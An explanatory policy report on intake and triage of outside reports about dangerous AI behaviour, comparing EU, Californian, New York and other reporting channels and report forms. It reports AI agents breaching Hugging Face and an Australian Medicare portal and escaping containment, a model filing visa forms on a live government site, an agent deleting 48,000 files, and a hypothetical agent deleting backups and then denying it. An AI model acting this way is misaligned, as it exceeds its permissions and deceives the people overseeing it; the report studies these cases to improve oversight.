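# How AI oversight bodies should receive and triage reports from outside users and researchers

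## What outside reports are and why oversight bodies need them

An outside report is an account of dangerous or faulty behaviour by an AI system, written by someone who does not work for the company that built it. The writer might be a user whose chatbot gave bad medical advice, a researcher who found a way around a model's safeguards, or a company whose servers were broken into by an AI agent, a model that acts by itself through software tools. Some of these reports go only to the developer. Others go to an oversight body, which is a public authority, or a body acting for one, that supervises AI developers or receives safety reports about their models. California, New York and the EU legally require developers to report certain serious events. Ordinary users and independent researchers have no such duty, so what an oversight body learns from them depends on whether they can find where to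 send a report and what happens to it after they send it.

### Flaws, incidents and hazards

People in the field use "flaw", "incident" and "hazard" loosely, but the differences between them determine which reports a body will accept. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a shared reporting form, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An incident is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Security professionals call much the same thing a vulnerability.

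Flaw is the broadest of these terms because it requires neither malice nor harm. A chatbot that gives reckless mental-health advice when a user phrases a question a certain way has a flaw from the day of its release. An incident occurs when someone acts on the advice and gets hurt. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a hazard that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June 2026. They showed that publicly available AI models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads from device to device. This is a hazard because the conditions for an attack exist even if no one has launched one.

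An oversight body that accepts only incident reports will learn of a danger after it has hurt someone. If it accepts reports of flaws too, it can learn of dangers earlier, but it will receive many reports about flaws that never hurt anyone. The word "implicit" also matters, because it lets outsiders report behaviour that the developer never thought to forbid.

### Who reports

In this report, an outside reporter is a user, independent researcher, red-teamer or affected organisation with no job or contract at the developer. (A red-teamer tries to make a model misbehave to find its faults.) An insider, such as an employee or contractor, works for the developer or has a professional connection to it. Insiders can see internal test results and messages, and they can lose their livelihood for passing them on.

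Evaluators whom the developer engages fall between insiders and outsiders. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort evaluations by distance from the company, though they concede that there are grey areas all along the scale. In-house evaluations are first-party, contracted evaluations are second-party, and evaluations by researchers who have no contract with the company are third-party.

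The middle position gives investigators access to internal records, but the company can limit what they examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company in July 2026, OpenAI asked two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. It gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, which no outsider could have obtained. But it asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), although the activity leading up to the breach had begun in May. An outside reporter has no such limit on scope but can't see the company's files.

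### Who receives

The bodies that might receive such a report have very different powers. A regulator with enforcement powers can compel companies to act. The European Commission's AI Office, for instance, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models (the EU's term for models that can do many kinds of task and be built into many products), and the Commission can demand documents from these providers, require changes and impose fines. An outside report may give a regulator reason to open a case, but only within the limits of its statute.

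California instead sends developers' reports to an emergency agency, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Such an office exists to coordinate responses to harm already under way, so it is better suited to handling a live attack than bad advice that accumulates slowly.

A government AI institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, tests models. It can try to reproduce what a reporter saw and judge how serious the problem is, but the UK institute cannot order a developer to fix anything.

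Software security coordinators, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, take reports about any company's systems and work with the other organisations concerned. They mostly depend on the goodwill of the companies they contact. In the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, CERT's channel provides for public disclosure but CISA's does not, a difference that researchers hoping to publish would want to know about before reporting.

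Public incident databases also document harm from AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor to give policymakers evidence of such harm. A database can preserve a case and place it alongside similar ones, but it cannot make anyone fix a model. Longpre and colleagues classify the independent AI Incident Database as one that publishes reports without coordinating a response among the affected parties.

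### Why developers' own reports are not enough

A developer can report only what it has noticed, even though it has the logs and knows the model, and the law can require it to report. In the most serious public case of 2026, someone else noticed the problem first.

Hugging Face runs an online repository of AI models and datasets. In the week of 13 July 2026, it detected an intrusion into its production systems, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. Drawing on more than 17,000 recorded events, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The company could not tell whose model the system used ("used LLM still not known").

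OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data, according to Forlini's account of OpenAI's later technical report. On 19 July an internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity. On 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents, running in an internal test, were the intruders, and on 21 July it said so publicly. Hugging Face had learned who was responsible only that week, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, and also that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped it when the two teams connected. These statements can both be true, since OpenAI's internal alert came three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach publicly.

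OpenAI also had earlier signals. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the agents caused an outage a few days before the intrusion by overloading an internal software repository, and the investigation that followed showed that they had compromised it. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

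This case supports only limited conclusions. Hugging Face is an AI company with its own security team and automated detection, unlike most victims. Its report also lacked the most important fact, the name of the developer, which only OpenAI's investigation supplied. It isn't clear from the dates whether the disclosure prompted that discovery or whether the alert of 19 July would have led to it anyway. Still, for several days the victim's account was the only one that an authority could have acted on, and a form that required the name of the model would have rejected it.

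A second case from the same summer is partly a counterexample. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No outsider reported the breach, so outside reports could not have replaced the developer's. Australian agencies also failed to notice it, and an inquiry will examine why, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs and had documented it by 12 August. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, as the correspondence in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows. A developer can therefore know of a breach for four weeks before the victim hears of it.

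Developers also have some choice about whether to speak at all. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. Legal duties limit that choice only partly. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold of the state's law, which covers only a narrow class of severe events. Herbosch (2026) judges in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU's law did cover the breach but may not cover the next one.

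When the breach became public, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier model developers that had disclosed a model's escape from containment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had no escapes, or may have had some and not disclosed them. An authority that hears only from developers has a hard time telling which.

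Some developers do report their own incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that Anthropic itself told the government, and that a White House task force soon afterwards assigned an official to design a process for AI labs to flag incidents. That process should bring in more reports and bring them in faster, but it is for labs and doesn't settle where a company in Hugging Face's position would send a report.

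*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, argues more broadly that existing reporting regimes must have important gaps. It reasons that several jurisdictions already require reports, yet the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. This inference is a little hasty because mandatory reports can be confidential, and OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about Hugging Face, so officials may know about incidents that the public does not. Even so, the list of sources is significant because AI firms' reports about themselves are only one of them.

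Even an honest developer is also badly placed to see some problems. General-purpose models end up in settings their makers never considered, and Longpre and colleagues argue that outside experts and users bring knowledge of those settings, along with independence and sheer numbers. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often defeats another's, but each company watches only its own product. Longpre and Appel add that researchers who find such a flaw often tell only one developer, or nobody. And when people download a model and run it on their own machines, as with the models in the Toronto worm demonstration, the developer has no logs to check. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting largely because of open models and the agents people build on them.

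### From intake to closure

Handling a report begins with intake, when the report arrives through a form, portal, address or phone line with enough detail for staff to use it. Staff then triage reports, deciding which to act on, in what order and how fast. Next, they check whether the model behaves as the reporter described and compare the report with others to see whether it is part of a pattern. They assign the case to a person or team with the skill and authority to pursue it. The findings are shared with developers who can fix the flaw, with other authorities and eventually with the public. When staff close the case, they record the reason and reply to the reporter.

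The Medicare breach shows the early steps in unusual detail, because OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning. Staff first saw it in a daily sweep at 2.12 on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later, and began triage. They started validating the claim on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday, five days after the email arrived. It took about four more days, or nine in total by Information Age's count, before the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute all knew.

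An oversight body can make two kinds of error when handling outside reports. It can miss a danger by setting aside, or never reading, a report that is true and serious, or it can raise a false alarm by spending effort on a report that is mistaken, trivial or invented. Unless the quality of information improves, a rule that reduces one error increases the other.

When an oversight body receives more reports than it can investigate, false alarms can cause it to miss real dangers by taking up investigators' time. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive in a month, 20 of them describe a serious danger, and staff have time to investigate 100 of those that pass an initial screen, taken in no particular order. A lenient screen that passes 90% of the serious reports and 5% of the rest sends investigators 517 reports, of which 18 are serious. A strict screen that passes 60% of the serious reports and 1% of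 the rest sends about 112, of which 12 are serious. The strict screen rejects eight serious reports and the lenient one only two, but staff will reach about eleven serious reports under the strict screen and three or four under the lenient one.

False alarms are also easier to notice than missed dangers. Staff know about every false alarm because they worked on it, but they learn of a missed danger only if the harm later comes to light and somebody connects it with the old report. A body that adjusts its screen in response to the mistakes it sees will therefore tend to make the screen stricter over time, whether or not it should.

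## The channels open to outside reporters today

Five official channels for reports about AI models exist or are about to open. The EU's AI Office runs three and California's Office of Emergency Services runs one. New York's financial regulator will run the fifth, under a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The general public may use three of the five, but none clearly accepts evidence of a model flaw that hasn't yet hurt anyone, which is what an independent researcher is most likely to have.

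| Channel | Who may use it | Subject | Reporter's name | What the body must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU complaint tool | Anyone | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Required | Take the complaint into account |
| EU downstream-provider channel | Companies that build on a general-purpose model | Breaches of the duties on those models | Required | Examine the complaint |
| EU whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Breaches by providers of models and of some systems | Optional | Keep the reporter's identity confidential |
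| California portal | Anyone | Critical safety incidents | Not among the required items | Nothing (it may review the report) |
| New York mechanism, from 2027 | Anyone | Critical safety incidents | Not among the required items | Nothing (it may review the report) |

### The EU complaint tool

The complaint tool is based on a provision of the European Union's AI Act, *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024). Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 sets no deadline and gives the complainant no right to a decision.

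National authorities handle complaints about most AI systems. The AI Office handles complaints about two groups of systems, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising. The first is systems made by the same company as the general-purpose model they run on, such as a developer's own chatbot. The second is AI inside very large online platforms and search engines, such as YouTube, TikTok and Google Search. If a start-up builds an app on another company's model, complaints about the app go to a national authority.

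Complainants must give their name, contact details, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the suspected breach. The European Commission promises them a reference number, confidential treatment and a notice if the complaint falls outside the AI Office's remit. With the complainant's consent, the office may pass the complaint to a national authority.

The Commission also tells people not to use the tool for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of general-purpose model providers. They must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks (dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole), report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

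Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a chatbot give working help with a biological weapon. The developer may have failed in its duty to reduce systemic risks, but that duty is in Article 55, so the tool does not accept the complaint. The researcher could complain about the chatbot as an AI system, but would have to name a rule for AI systems that the chatbot breaks. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2027, and the rules that now apply to an ordinary chatbot mainly ban certain harmful practices, such as manipulation, and require openness about the use of AI. A weak safeguard against questions about weapons does not obviously break any of these rules.

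The tool works better for a user whom a chatbot has manipulated into self-harm, because the Act's ban on harmful manipulation applies to AI systems. It may also help someone harmed by a developer's own agent. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission applies the rules for AI systems to them.

The exclusion follows from the Act's division of supervision between market surveillance authorities, which cover systems, and the Commission, which covers models under separate powers. Keeping the exclusion could also spare the AI Office thousands of complaints from authors and publishers about the copyright duties in Article 53. But the Commission could avoid that problem by excluding only copyright complaints, which would leave the tool open to safety researchers.

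### The EU channels for companies and insiders

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is a dedicated channel for complaints about suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the *EU AI Act*. Downstream providers are companies that build an AI system on a general-purpose model. To complain, they must explain why they qualify and email a signed form to the AI Office with enough information for officials to assess the suspected breach. The Act also requires them to give the model provider's point of contact, the relevant facts and the provisions concerned. The Commission then examines the complaint.

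A company in Hugging Face's position would struggle to use this channel, because being attacked by a model does not make a company a downstream provider of that model.

Companies that do qualify have commercial reasons to stay quiet. As PPC Land points out, a company that complains does so under its own name, against a supplier it depends on. The supplier can get access to the file to defend itself, and the Commission keeps the personal data in it for ten years after closing the case.

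An independent researcher might try to qualify by releasing a small app built on the model, since the Act's definition of a provider includes people who give their products away. This might work for someone who already has such an app, but the Commission could reasonably object to an app that exists only to create a right to complain.

The best-designed EU channel is for insiders. According to the European Commission, people professionally connected to a provider can report anonymously through the AI Act Whistleblower Tool and attach documents. They can then use a secure inbox to follow the report's progress and answer officials' questions while staying anonymous. The tool covers providers of general-purpose models, so an employee can report the breaches that the public complaint tool excludes.

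A researcher with no tie to the developer cannot use this channel. A red-teamer under contract to the developer probably can. It's less clear whether a researcher who has only received free access to a model has a professional connection to the developer.

The Commission requires complainants to give their names so that it can assess and handle their complaints properly. Its whistleblower tool weakens that argument, because the tool has an inbox that lets officials question people without knowing their names. PPC Land found a secure inbox in the complaint tool's menu too, so the obstacle is probably not technical. Names help officials spot complaints from competitors, but officials could give anonymous complaints less weight instead of refusing them.

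### Alerts from the EU's scientific panel

Article 90 of the AI Act offers an indirect route through the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel may send the office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter rules on systemic risk. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. The Commission may then use its investigative powers, which include evaluating the model.

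A researcher could send evidence to a member of the panel and hope that the panel takes it up. This route would work well for the bioweapon prompt, because the panel needs only to suspect a risk, not to identify a breach. It would work much less well for a missing document or a late incident report, unless the researcher could connect it to a specific danger.

The researcher would also have no right to an answer. The panel need not consider the evidence, and the Commission need not act on an alert. In practice this route probably favours researchers whom panel members already know. Others can write to the AI Office directly, since Article 89 allows it to monitor model providers on its own initiative, but the Act doesn't require the Office to examine informal letters from the public.

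### California's portal

California's law lets more kinds of people report, but on far fewer subjects. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, required the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to create a reporting mechanism for both frontier developers and the public. The portal is now live. On its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the office invites the public to submit reports confidentially.

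The law requires a report to include four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A critical safety incident is one of four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
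- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. A frontier model is one whose training took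 more than 10^26 computing operations.

Three of the four kinds of event require someone to have suffered harm, so the bioweapon prompt would not qualify before an attack, however well the researcher documented it. The fourth, deception of the developer, can count before any harm occurs, but an outsider can rarely observe it because the controls and monitoring records are inside the company.

The form is also hard for outsiders to complete. An attack victim can describe what happened on its own servers but, like Hugging Face, may not know whether the model exceeded the computing threshold or whether the developer was using it internally.

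A harm threshold can exclude most of the safety incidents that people would otherwise report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. The proportions for AI may be quite different.

Under the law, the Office of Emergency Services "shall review" reports from developers but "may review" reports from members of the public, so staff could legally leave every public report unread. Legislators may have wanted to protect a small office from too many irrelevant messages, which is a reasonable concern. But as a result, staff only have to read reports from the companies with the most reason to downplay an incident.

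Nobody outside the office can yet tell how it uses this discretion. The portal page doesn't show how many reports the office has received, and SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from the state's public records law. That exemption helps protect people who file reports, but it also prevents journalists from checking whether the office ignores their reports. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but the summary need not include reports from the public that staff never reviewed.

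### What California may change

California has begun to revise these rules. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) led to recommendations that the state published on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing, expand safety incident reporting and gain the power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

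Most of these proposals concern what companies must do. Expanded reporting would help outside reporters if legislators widened the definition to include flaws and near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't), or if they required the office to review public reports. The shutdown power would also matter to outsiders, because if a member of the public now convinces the office that a model is dangerous, SB 53 lets the office pass the report to other parts of government but not stop the model.

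*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, treats the triage of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also calls on the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Under SB 53, companies describe their own risks and public bodies check what they say. Outside reports, if someone reads them, let those bodies do some of that checking with few resources.

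### New York and Illinois

New York copied much of California's design. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates a reporting mechanism for developers and the public with the same four items. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management, the office "shall" review developers' reports and "may" review the public's, as in California. The act also defines a critical safety incident the same way, so the bioweapon prompt would fall outside the definition in New York too.

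California's emergency office runs that state's channel, while a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, a regulator that has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade, will run New York's. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the department may make whatever rules it needs to implement the Act. California's emergency office has no such broad power. New York could therefore set a procedure for public reports, such as a deadline for a first reading, without an amendment to the law.

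Large developers will also pay the New York office's operating costs, each covering a proportionate share. This money could fund staff to read public reports, though the Act does not require the office to spend any of it that way. The office must consider passing incident reports to the state's attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

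From 2028, the office will publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed and anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It could therefore also publish the number of public reports it received, including those it decided not to review.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states' laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists incident reporting among the subjects all three cover. Requiring developers to report incidents does not by itself let the public report them, so a would-be reporter in Illinois would need to check for a separate provision that opens the mechanism to them.

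Federal policy could affect all of these channels. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a minimal national standard, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws possible prime targets. If a court struck down either law in full, that law's public reporting channel would end along with the duties it places on developers.

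### The UK and the US federal government

The UK has no AI-specific law that gives the public a right to report a dangerous model, and Parliament has given the AI Security Institute no duty to receive or answer public reports. People have to find a regulator that covers the type of harm they want to report. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office takes complaints about the misuse of personal data, and the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme takes reports about faulty medical devices, including software. A dangerous ability in a general-purpose model may not be covered by any regulator.

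Wei and Heim found in July 2025 that the US federal government had only proposals for AI incident reporting, including bills to create or explore voluntary reporting at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A White House official is now designing an incident process, but it is for AI labs. Outsiders can report a software vulnerability to the cybersecurity agency CISA or a deceptive product to the Federal Trade Commission, but neither agency is an obvious place to report that a chatbot helps with weapons.

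Most users would probably not go to a government body first. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. Some governments have responded by requiring companies to provide reporting channels. China's rules on generative AI require service providers to let users report problems, and SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a way for people to contact them.

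Companies' own reporting channels are useful because the company can fix the reported flaw. But an oversight body that wants to know what users have seen would need developers to pass on the serious reports they receive, in addition to running its own portal. SB 53 requires developers to do this only if a report reveals a critical safety incident.

### Should an enforcer or a neutral body run the channel?

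California nearly made the same choice as New York. An earlier version of SB 53 would have had the Attorney General run the reporting mechanism, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. Reports would have gone straight to the official who enforces the law and can seek penalties. The final law instead assigned the mechanism to an emergency office that can refer reports but cannot punish anyone.

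Wei and Heim examined this choice by reviewing incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They distinguish between helping an industry learn from its mistakes and helping the authorities hold someone responsible. Few reporting systems do both well, because the threat of a fine discourages people from reporting their own errors.

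That is the main argument for a neutral body. Another is that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. The best-known neutral system is in aviation, where NASA collects safety reports so that pilots do not have to send them to their regulator.

The Federal Railroad Administration set up a programme similar to the one for airlines, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. A neutral operator was not enough for success, so industry support must also matter a great deal. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies, which compete fiercely and share little about their models, would support a voluntary system as airlines did.

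The evidence for having enforcers receive reports comes from systems closer to what outside reporters need. In the nine industries, regulators generally handle reports from the public and from users of products. Wei and Heim cite research in which public reporting to regulators improved product safety, and they expect a stronger effect where the regulator can act on what it learns. They also cite Kesari's finding that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Those companies were reporting on themselves, so the result supports enforcement in general more than it supports a public channel run by an enforcer.

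The argument for neutrality is also much weaker when the reporter is an outsider. A pilot who reports a mistake is admitting something the regulator could punish, whereas a user who reports a chatbot is describing someone else's conduct and may well want the authorities to punish it. Outsiders usually fear that the developer will close their account or sue them, and a neutral operator does little about that. Researchers who broke a company's terms of service or a computer crime law during their tests are an exception, because they have good reason to hesitate before writing to an attorney general.

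For most outside reports, then, a body with enforcement powers looks like the better final destination, but not necessarily the better first point of contact. An enforcer's powers come from a statute, and it tends to build its form around what that statute covers. With the EU complaint tool, for example, people must work out which article a model has breached before they know whether they may use the form. A neutral intake office could accept the facts first and leave the legal classification to its staff.

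The US Coast Guard's National Response Center gives people a single point of contact for many kinds of emergency, so callers do not need to know which agency is responsible. It sends reports of ecological damage to the Environmental Protection Agency and reports of railway accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration.

A similar front desk for AI would face two difficulties. First, every transfer takes time. In Australia, notice of the Medicare breach took nine days to reach all the offices that needed it. Second, many AI flaws fall outside any agency's powers, whereas the Coast Guard's center has agencies to send its reports to. The front desk would have to keep those cases itself, with staff who can judge whether they are serious, or the reports would still be ignored.

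Wei and Heim's comparison cannot settle the question. They chose industries with well-established reporting systems, so systems that failed early are largely missing from their sample, and the industries differ in many ways besides who receives the reports. California and New York will provide a closer comparison from 2027, when both states will be asking the public for the same four items under the same definition, California through an emergency office and New York through a regulator. Researchers can learn from this only if both offices publish how many public reports they receive and how many they review, which neither law requires.

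## What a report must contain

California requires four items in a report, and New York will require the same four from 2027, but the name of the AI model is not one of them. The web page of the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* doesn't mention technical details either. A reporter could therefore satisfy all three authorities without telling the authorities' staff which system to test or how to test it.

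### What existing forms collect

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, a shared reporting form, by comparing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems belong to AI developers, security coordinators, incident databases and the OECD. The experts included people who file reports and people who receive them.

The 12 systems have little in common. OpenAI's form for security flaws has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Only three accept anonymous reports. Only CERT's and Google's forms include a question about whether the flaw is already public, although recipients told the researchers they need the answer to set priorities.

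A longer form doesn't always ask for more information. Longpre and colleagues also counted the categories of information that each form explicitly requests. OpenAI's seven-field form covers 11 categories, whereas its form for harmful content has 12 to 15 fields and covers eight. Most of the reporting systems record only the model's name, or leave everything else about the AI system to a free-text box. The researchers reviewed the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since.

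### Short forms and detailed reports

Security researchers in the consultation warned that too many required fields would put people off reporting. Recipients wanted more detail: the version, the product, the reporter's country and a link to the session. A long form takes more time to fill in, and some reporters will give up, but a short one leaves the recipient to spend time later chasing details from someone who may no longer answer.

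FLARE-AI deals with this by requiring little from everyone and offering further questions to those who can answer them. It opens with three yes/no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The answers about harm and bad intent determine whether the report is classified as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard, and which questions appear next. For example, someone reporting reckless medical advice does not have to answer questions about an attacker's methods.

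A report must include six fields: the reporter's identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional, so the identifier need not be a name. Reporters can enter "unknown" for the system, as Hugging Face would have had to do in July 2026. Those who want to say more can fill in up to 30 fields in total.

The OECD produced a form of similar size by cutting 88 possible criteria to 29, seven of them mandatory, according to its article *From deepfake scams to biased AI*. The mandatory criteria include the type of harm, its severity and the AI system's connection to the incident. A researcher who has found a flaw that has not yet hurt anyone would struggle to fill these in, so the list suits a database of past incidents better than an early-warning channel.

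FLARE-AI saves each report as a machine-readable file, which software can sort, compare with other reports, convert into the formats other organisations use, and send to several recipients automatically. But the file can still contain mistakes. In the sample report that Longpre and colleagues published, the system field lists GPT-3.5-Turbo, but according to the description, the reporter extracted data from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Software that sorted reports by the system field would miss those two models.

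The study did not measure whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up triage. Its evidence comes from demonstrations, written comments and sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found. These sessions exposed confusing terms and missing options, which the designers fixed. But the participants were experts, so we can learn little from the results about how ordinary users would cope.

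Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, described the July version of their reporting tool as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Practical use therefore could not have shown, by the time of release, whether a short or a long form works better. The tool does not format reports for regulators, but its code is open source and an oversight body could adapt it. The body could also compare the two forms by assigning them to visitors at random and counting how many usable reports each produces.

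### The fields an oversight body needs

In a hypothetical example of a good report, a researcher asks an AI agent to free disk space on a test computer. In 3 of 20 runs, the agent deletes the backups without permission and then denies deleting them.

Real agents have done similar damage. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, though that agent apologised afterwards.

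| Field | The researcher's entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Agent X 2.4 (an invented product), as displayed in the program |
| Access route | The developer's own desktop program, used in the UK |
| Settings | Standard, except that the agent could run commands without approval |
| Tools and permissions | Could read and delete any file; written instructions told it to ask before deleting anything outside the temporary folder |
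| Prompts | "The disk is nearly full. Free up some space." Afterwards: "Did you delete any backups?" |
| Behaviour | Deleted the backup folder without asking, then answered that it had removed only temporary files |
| Number of tries | 20 runs on 10 November 2026, each on a fresh copy of the same computer; the behaviour appeared in 3 |
| Evidence | Complete logs of all 20 runs, with session numbers |
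| Harm so far | None, because the backups were dummy files |
| Who else knows | The developer, since 12 November; nothing is public; the researcher plans to publish in February 2027 |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the exact version lets staff repeat the test and group reports about the same system. The access route matters because people can use the same model through the developer's website, a programming interface or another company's product, and each may add its own instructions and tools. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the reporter's location because their legal duties vary by country. A user who can't find the version number should give the product's name and the date, since the developer can usually work out the version from those.

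Settings include technical values such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. For an agent, its tools and permissions usually matter more. Ezell and colleagues note that some of these may be known only to the user, such as which accounts the agent was given access to. In the example, the researcher had turned off the step in which a person approves each command, and the developer might argue that this amounted to permission to delete the backups. The report has to include the written instruction to ask first because it is evidence against that argument.

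Staff need the prompts and outputs word for word and in order, because a summary can leave out the sentence that caused the behaviour. Ordinary users can often supply them. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) analysed more than 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X and identified 698 incidents in which AI systems appeared to pursue goals against their users' wishes, hide what they were doing, or both.

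Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider links to shared chatbot conversations stronger evidence than screenshots, because users can't alter the text and the links usually contain much more of the conversation. Screenshots are still useful for agents that run outside a chat window, as in the backup example. Even a genuine link may leave out instructions the user saved elsewhere, such as telling the chatbot to play a villain, so the form should include a question about them.

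Logs are especially important when a report accuses an agent of deception. Ezell and colleagues observe that agents sometimes cannot see the full results of the commands they run. An agent might therefore deny a deletion only because it never received confirmation. In the example, the logs show that in all three runs the agent received confirmation before the researcher questioned it, which makes that explanation unlikely.

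METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Many of the public accounts gave so little detail that METR found them hard to grade. No agent effectively erased evidence from its logs in any of the 44 cases, so complete logs would probably have made the grading easier.

Some evidence is available only from the developer, including any hidden instructions and, often, the reasoning text the model produced before acting. A session number helps the developer find these records, but they may not last. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI allowed some customers to have nothing stored. If an oversight body receives the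 date and session number quickly, it can ask the developer to keep the records before they are deleted.

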